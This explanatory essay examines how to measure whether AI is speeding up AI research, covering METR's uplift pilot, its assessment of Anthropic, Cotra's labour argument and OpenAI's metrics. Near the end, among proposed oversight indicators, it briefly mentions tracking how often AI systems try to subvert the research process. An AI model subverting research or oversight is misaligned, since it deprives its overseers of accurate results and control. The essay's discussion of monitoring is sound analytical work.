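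The LessWrong post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* also recommends using fixed tasks, such as writing a basic JavaScript interpreter. Researchers would estimate how long each task takes a person without AI, perhaps 80 hours for the interpreter, and then time people who use the latest AI. With 50 tasks that each take about an hour with AI, testing a new model would cost around $10,000, or perhaps ten times as much if the participants were experts in a field such as AI research.

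The weak point of this plan is the estimate of unassisted time. If the interpreter actually takes 40 hours by hand, the calculated speed-up is twice as large as it should be. The error cancels when researchers compare two AI models on the same task, because they divide the same estimate by the time taken with each model.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, compares two models in this way and needs no estimate of unassisted time. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active human time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model to a particular use). Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the performance that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

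This design addresses several faults of the developer trials. Participants don't have to work without AI and can't choose convenient tasks. A script's running time is easy to measure, so the two groups' results are easier to compare than pieces of code written for different purposes. Counting active human time also reduces confusion about what to record while an agent works alone.

The 1.8 is the gain from replacing Opus 4.6 with Fable 5, rather than the gain over working without AI. If people reached the same target 1.5 times as fast with Opus 4.6 as without AI, they would reach it about 2.7 times as fast with Fable 5. Multiplying the ratios is valid only when both use the same target.

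One task is also a narrow basis for conclusions about research. Making existing code faster is the kind of tuning AI agents have done best at. On Epoch AI's InnovationEval, where the task was to invent a training method, Fable 5 made no real improvement. If work like METR's task makes up 30% of a research project and the rest takes as long as before, doing that part 1.8 times as fast makes the whole project only 1.15 times as fast. Active human time also leaves out the computing power used to run the models, which matters to a company that could use the same chips for experiments.

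### Results that nobody had reached before

METR could measure how long each group took to reach the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result because both groups reached it. If the Fable 5 group went on to do better, the experiment can't show how long the Opus 4.6 group would have needed to catch up, since that group stopped after eight hours.

Claims about the overall pace of AI progress face this problem constantly. Suppose a company says it made two years of progress in one. To check this by comparing times, we would need to know when the company would have reached its present level with its old methods. The company could find out by keeping a separate team on the old methods, but the answer would arrive years late, and no company is likely to pay for it.

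Analysts extend the earlier trend instead, which makes the result depend on the scale. The next table shows four models, released a year apart, that score 10, 20, 30 and 50. It compares the latest yearly gain with the average of the previous two on three scales, all of which rank the models in the same order.

| Scale | Scores on this scale | Earlier average gain | Latest gain | Years of earlier progress in the latest year |
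|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 10, 20, 30, 50 | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Base-2 logarithm of the score | 3.3, 4.3, 4.9, 5.6 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.9 |
| 2^(score/10) | 2, 4, 8, 32 | 3 | 24 | 8 |

Depending on the scale, the latest year contains two years of progress, slightly less than one, or eight. A claim of "two years of progress in one" therefore needs an interval scale, even though it sounds like a comparison of times. It also assumes that the old trend would have continued. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

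Times are easier to compare behind the frontier, where several companies have reached the same level. But a company that arrives later can copy published methods and train on better hardware, so making the same progress in half the time does not show that research has become twice as fast.

### Forecasting years of progress in less time

Anyone writing a forecasting question about compressed progress has to solve the same problem in advance. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study from August 2025, surveyed eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting and ten "superforecasters" with excellent records in general forecasting contests. METR ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute.

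The main question was whether AI progress would become three times as fast. METR defined this in terms of effective compute, asking whether there would be a two-year period before 2029 in which it grew by at least the same factor as in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

METR measures growth in effective compute between two models by asking how much more computation developers would have needed to match the later model with the algorithms available when the earlier one appeared. The developers would have about three months to adapt those algorithms to the larger scale. If the later model uses twice as much computation as the earlier one, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

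This definition provides the missing scale by counting equal factors of computation as equal amounts of progress. The factor can still depend on which algorithms are used for comparison. If the excess loss falls with an exponent of 0.05 under new methods and 0.04 under old ones, a tenfold increase in computation with the new methods reduces the excess loss by the same factor as an 18-fold increase with the old.

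Someone also has to decide when two models perform equally well. Because a model's error in predicting text doesn't reflect many later improvements, METR's definition relies on a hypothetical panel of experts who would use benchmarks and other tests to compare the models' economic value. The panel only has to recognise when two models are equally valuable, which is easier than judging how much more valuable one is. But one of the two would often be an unbuilt model that uses the old algorithms with vastly more computation.

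To meet the threshold of tripling the overall rate of progress, software progress would have to become almost six times as fast, on a logarithmic scale, if computation kept growing at the same rate. Computation has grown an estimated 4.1-fold a year and training efficiency an estimated 2.7-fold. At those rates, effective compute grows about 11-fold a year and 1.8-million-fold in six years. Fitting that increase into two years without faster growth in computation would require training efficiency to rise about 330-fold a year. Both groups of forecasters thought a large acceleration in physical computation was unlikely, and that improvements made after the main training run were the most likely part to speed up.

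The table gives the median probability of a threefold acceleration, first unconditionally and then assuming that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects.

| Forecasters | No condition | If AI is better at month-long projects |
|---|---|---|
| AI forecasting experts | 20% | 20.5% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 18% |

The condition brought the two groups' forecasts closer together, almost entirely because the superforecasters changed theirs. Neither group thought they would learn much from AI beating people on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, since many expected this by 2027 anyway. The experts thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not if a panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

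The groups disagreed far more about the consequences. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each of four extreme events, such as world energy use halving or doubling within a year, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher forecasts when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained.

The medians are unreliable because there were only 18 participants, some of whom disagreed by several orders of magnitude. The participants also seem to have understood the acceleration differently, despite METR's detailed definition. The experts generally took it to imply artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can, while the superforecasters were split. Part of their disagreement about the consequences may come from different ideas of what three years of progress would include.

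## What measured acceleration at AI companies shows

On 5 November 2026 METR published its assessment of whether research at Anthropic has accelerated. Nobody can measure how long Anthropic's old methods would have taken to produce its newest models, so METR compared growth rates on a capability index. It concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and an answer someone can check.

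### METR's access and the redactions

METR's team, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews with employees and studied internal figures on AI use, staffing, training compute and benchmark scores. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

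The data included scores for models that Anthropic had not released. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to those models. METR did learn when each became available to most Anthropic employees, so it could put released and unreleased models on one timeline.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published text. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic explained that this information could help other developers speed up. METR could still state its main conclusions and say which depended on redacted evidence. But it says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't judge whether they would have interpreted it the same way.

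The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table compares growth since October 2025 with growth in the earlier period.

| Analysis | Recent growth divided by earlier growth |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

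METR's overall judgement also draws on the redacted evidence. Most of the team, but not all, settled on a doubling, and METR would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3.

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that including unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. These newer internal models make a lasting change in the pace of progress more likely. The results from released models alone could also be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at its old pace.

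### How a slight curve in the index changes the ratio

Every ratio in the table divides points gained per year near the top of the index by points gained per year lower down, so each analysis assumes that a point is the same size everywhere on its index. According to Brinsa, the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so it does not test this assumption.

Suppose the index rose by one point a month for 19 months, then by 1.9 points a month for a year, gaining 19 points in the first period and about 23 in the second. Suppose also that each point represents 1% less progress than the one before. The last point then represents about two thirds as much progress as the first, and the average point in the second period represents 81% as much as the average point in the first. The true acceleration is therefore 1.9 × 0.81, or about 1.5.

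| Progress represented by each point, compared with the one before | Last point compared with the first | True acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 3% less | 0.28 | 1.0 |
| 2% less | 0.43 | 1.2 |
| 1% less | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| The same | 1 | 1.9 |
| 1% more | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 2% more | 2.3 | 2.9 |

A curve this slight would be hard to see on a chart, but it can remove most of the acceleration or increase it by half. METR's alternative analyses suggest that this is a real problem. Brinsa attributes the range of 1.1 to 2.9 to different assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, and says that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. These assumptions determine the shape of the S-curve that converts scores into capability. Lewis considered the choice of curve a minor problem for the overall pattern of progress, but it seems to matter a great deal for a ratio of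 two growth rates.

Still, all the published alternative estimates are above 1, so the evidence that Anthropic sped up is stronger than the evidence that it doubled its pace.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but calls this share substantially uncertain. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, 80% of the increase is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagree about AI's share, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

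### Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress

The difference between 1.7 and 2 matters because Anthropic has a policy threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version in force since July 2026. Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress in overall capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI automating research, not to growth in compute or other inputs.

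In August 2026 Anthropic said in the public version of its risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private data that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

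METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. By November, Anthropic had stated in its stock-market filing that it might "imminently" meet the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

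A 1% change in the value of successive points moves the result by about 0.4, so an index is too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The comparison also needs the right starting rate, which under the policy is the fastest sustained rate before AI made much difference. METR's baseline may include an unusually slow stretch for Anthropic. If the fastest earlier rate was 20% above METR's baseline, the measured 1.9 becomes 1.6. However, the policy also applies if Anthropic only expects a doubling, and AI need only be a plausible cause, so Anthropic could reasonably treat the threshold as met without a precise measurement.

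### From doubled progress to ten times the labour

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of capability progress, it must have made Anthropic's researchers much more than twice as fast.

The first separates software from hardware. The growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of training compute and software efficiency. If training compute keeps growing as before, software has to supply the whole increase. Let *s* be the share of earlier growth that came from software. To double the total, software must progress faster by a factor of:

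1 + 1/s

Software progress would then have sped up by a factor of 3 if software supplied half of the earlier growth, or 2.5 if it supplied two thirds. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable, but uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and how much of it AI caused. This calculation assumes that a doubled growth rate on the index means a doubled growth rate of effective compute, so it also requires equal steps on the index to represent equal proportional gains in effective compute.

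The second step works out how much research labour the faster software progress requires. Cotra assumes that labour and the compute used for experiments matter equally, so that the pace of software progress is proportional to the square root of each. If experiment compute stays on its old trend, labour must grow by the square of the speedup, so software progress that is two to three times as fast requires four to nine times the labour.

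The equal weighting is a convenient guess. The next table changes the exponent on labour and keeps everything else the same.

| Exponent on labour | Labour needed for twice the software progress | Labour needed for three times the software progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 8 times | 27 times |
| 1/2 (Cotra) | 4 times | 9 times |
| 2/3 | 2.8 times | 5.2 times |

The last step adjusts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so keeping that pace takes more and more labour. Cotra concludes that after several months the necessary speed-up may be about tenfold, though it could be substantially more or less.

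The growth equation shows how quickly this effect can build up. Suppose software efficiency used to double every year and now progresses 2.5 times as fast. Under Cotra's square-root assumption, this initially requires 2.5², or 6.25, times the labour. If the idea-difficulty parameter β is 1, the labour needed also grows with the square of software's lead over the old trend. After about three months, software is 26% ahead and researchers must be ten times as productive, which matches Cotra's figure. After a year, software is 2.8 times as efficient as the old trend predicts, and researchers must be 50 times as productive. Even if β is 0.5, they must be about 18 times as productive by then.

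METR's measured acceleration has already lasted about a year. The result of 50 suggests that one of the assumptions is wrong. Software may not be progressing 2.5 times as fast, or experiment compute may have grown faster than before. The result does not refute Cotra, because part of the acceleration came from causes other than AI, and AI's contribution probably grew gradually.

In this argument, ten times the labour means that each researcher works ten times as fast, as if ten days passed at Anthropic for every day outside. Hiring ten times as many people would probably achieve less, because the duplication parameter λ is likely below 1.

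Cotra notes that the result is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal polls in October, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. They voted with emoji reactions in Slack, and METR treats the answers as very loose evidence. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative answer in an earlier survey, the one behind its February risk report. Redwood Research has asked Anthropic what question it put to staff and how long they spent answering. The agreement between 10 and 12 adds little support to the argument because both figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

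### What OpenAI's figures measure

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the median member of the company's research organisation used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth of users used more than $7,000. In total, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour.

These figures measure input and show only how much OpenAI relies on agents. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed task adds a full agent-workday to the total, as does an agent that spends eight hours on a task a person could do in one hour. But *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes the 3.1 agent-workdays as "research output".

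Other figures measure activity. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its available compute had also grown. Fewer researchers were asking for help on one of the main internal support channels, and one team stopped holding help sessions. This is decent evidence that agents have relieved researchers of troubleshooting, which used to hold up experiments, but it does not show how much faster the research as a whole is going.

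OpenAI also classified the agents' work. All categories of research work grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the text the agents produced. Measuring by amount of text can understate the importance of planning, since the decision to start a project may take one sentence and the code for it thousands of lines. But the small share does suggest that people still make most of those decisions, as OpenAI says they do.

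On 18 November 2026 OpenAI published a second report, also titled *Research acceleration*, which sorts its measures into inputs, process and outputs. The outputs are lines of code changed, research experiments, and OpenAI's own version of the ECI. Researchers produce code and experiments, but counting these measures activity rather than AI progress. The table sorts OpenAI's measures by how close they come to measuring progress.

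| Measure | Type | What an increase can show |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on agents, agent-workdays | Input | Researchers use agents more |
| Lines of code changed | Activity | Researchers and agents write more code, of whatever value |
| Experiments per researcher | Activity | The company tests more, though perhaps on more chips |
| Share of assigned tasks completed | Output of single tasks | Agents do more of the work given to them |
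| OpenAI's capability index | Output of research | Models improve, and improve faster only if index points are equal steps |

Task success is the most useful of the measures that don't need an index. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents now complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. OpenAI's figure for March was 23%. The share has doubled, but the odds of success have risen 2.9-fold, so "twice as good" is only one way to describe the change. Researchers also choose which tasks to give the agents, and if they choose harder ones as the agents improve, the success rate will understate the improvement.

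The agents' success rate varies widely between kinds of work. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for running models. Suppose a project contains equal amounts of both kinds of work, people do whatever the agents fail at, and the agents' successes take no human time. People would still do 21% of the checks and 75% of the coding, which is 48% of the original work, so the project would go about twice as fast as without agents. Raising the 79% to 100% would make it only 2.7 times as fast. In practice, people also have to direct and check the agents. In OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

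### From more code to more finished work

The most dramatic figure is the eightfold rise in code output per engineer at Anthropic. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out what eight times as much code implies for research. He finds that if each line is as valuable and concise as before, every standard economic model he considered implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output. In a simple model where coding has a weight of 0.4 in research output and everything else stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^0.4, or about 2.3. If an average line is worth half as much as before, the factor falls to 4^0.4, or about 1.7. Kwa states the assumption about quality openly, and others at METR disagree with the modelling and the conclusion.

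Data from outside the AI companies suggest that software releases increase much less than coding activity. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan summarised in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%. On a logarithmic scale, the increase in releases (1.3 times) was about a quarter of the increase in activity (2.8 times). If the same relationship held at Anthropic, its eightfold increase in code would correspond to about 1.7 times as many releases.

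That calculation is only an illustration, because a release is not a research result and AI companies may be better than most at turning code into results. But everywhere, someone has to decide what to build, review the code, test it and combine it with other people's work before it leads to progress. If AI speeds up only the writing of code, unreviewed code accumulates. The number of releases also may not be proportional to improvement, since 30% more releases could contain far more or far less than 30% more improvement.

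### Whether the acceleration can continue

Several findings support a forecast of further acceleration. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent it over the next year. Researchers at Anthropic described early signs that AI could soon make important contributions to model training on its own, although it can't yet do so in the most important parts. The size of the measured acceleration surprised some experienced forecasters. Mowshowitz cites Ryan Greenblatt's forecast of an acceleration of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

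Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, by the same reasoning as in the growth models. But one year of faster progress does not show that *r*, the returns to research effort, is above 1. A company that adopts a useful new tool also speeds up, and then either continues at the higher rate or gradually slows down as ideas become harder to find. To tell these cases apart, METR would need to see the growth rate keep rising over several more models, on a scale that can be trusted at that level. METR's analysis of bottlenecks is also among the redacted material.

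Revenue is measured on a ratio scale, but faster growth in the industry's total doesn't necessarily mean that any company has sped up. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. This may only reflect a change in the mix of companies. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth rises as Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total. If one company starts at 10 and grows 3.5-fold every year while another starts at 1 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold, then 4.9-fold, then 6.4-fold.

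Compute may explain more of Anthropic's acceleration than METR's estimate suggests. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experiments use compute too. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute to test their ideas. Interviews at Anthropic fit this argument. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas.

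Tadepalli uses a model by Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the acceleration and compute for 45%. Dividing METR's 80% in this way reduces AI's share to 44% and attributes 36% to experiment compute.

The argument assumes that Anthropic could obtain the additional compute quickly and without much higher costs. Chips used for experiments are unavailable for training or serving customers, so each further shift probably costs more. If so, AI's share would be larger. OpenAI's experience suggests that compute can at least be reallocated quickly. In August, it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the chips allocated to models of that class fell by 59% in the following week. Work on other models made up for about 85% of the decline.

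METR could reasonably credit AI with both the labour and compute parts of the acceleration, because without AI's contribution Anthropic would have had less reason to buy the extra compute. But the distinction matters for forecasting a software intelligence explosion, in which hardware stays fixed and only the labour part can continue. Suppose labour and experiment compute have both risen 2.5-fold, making software progress 2.5 times as fast. With the same labour but no additional compute, it would be only 2.5^0.55, or about 1.7, times as fast. The same example weakens Cotra's argument for a tenfold speed-up, because if experiment compute rises along with labour, making software progress 2.5 times as fast requires 2.5 times the labour at the start, not 6.25 times.

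The other main objection is that the tasks measured may not represent research as a whole. AECI is built from benchmarks with answers that a computer can check, and METR is uncertain how far gains on them carry over to other work. Anthropic's models are also close to the maximum score on a growing number of these benchmarks, so the latest and most important part of the trend is the least certain. In a fixed-task pilot that did not use the index, METR found a 1.8-fold time saving from a newer model, but the task, speeding up an existing script, was also well specified. AI may improve much more slowly at choosing which result to pursue or noticing that an experiment addresses the wrong question. If such work takes up a growing share of researchers' time as AI does the rest, benchmark progress could continue to speed up while research as a whole gains less each year.

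### Indicators for companies to report

Companies hold much of the data that could settle these disagreements. Chan and colleagues propose 14 indicators in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (March 2026) and recommend which ones companies, governments and outside organisations should track. They warn that no single indicator measures automation or its effects perfectly, but say that several together can offset one another's weaknesses.

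They recommend that companies track how far automation has gone by recording the number of researchers, the distribution of compute between uses, and the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour, all of which are fairly easy to collect. Records of how researchers divide their time would also be informative but take more work. These quantities have natural units and true zeros, so years can be compared without an index. The distribution of compute would be especially useful now, because if Anthropic published how much of its compute went to experiments in 2025 and 2026, others could test Tadepalli's explanation directly.

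Chan and colleagues also want companies to compare progress in automating safety research with progress in automating other AI research. The simplest ways to do this are staff surveys and tests of AI research skills, while randomised trials would take more work. METR had planned a related check of how Anthropic divides its compute between safety and capabilities, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped it midway through the assessment.

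Other indicators cover human oversight. Companies could record how often they use AI in high-stakes decisions, what permissions their AI systems have, and how often those systems try to subvert the research process. They could also recheck past work to count the errors that human reviewers missed. These records would also help measure progress, because a research result with an undetected error is worth less than it appears.

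Some of this information is commercially sensitive, as Anthropic's redactions show. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish industry-wide totals. Outside auditors could also see data that the public can't. Such reports would make the inputs to AI research much easier to compare between companies, but they would not provide an interval scale for research output. A company that reported its staff, spending and compute exactly might still not know whether its progress had doubled.
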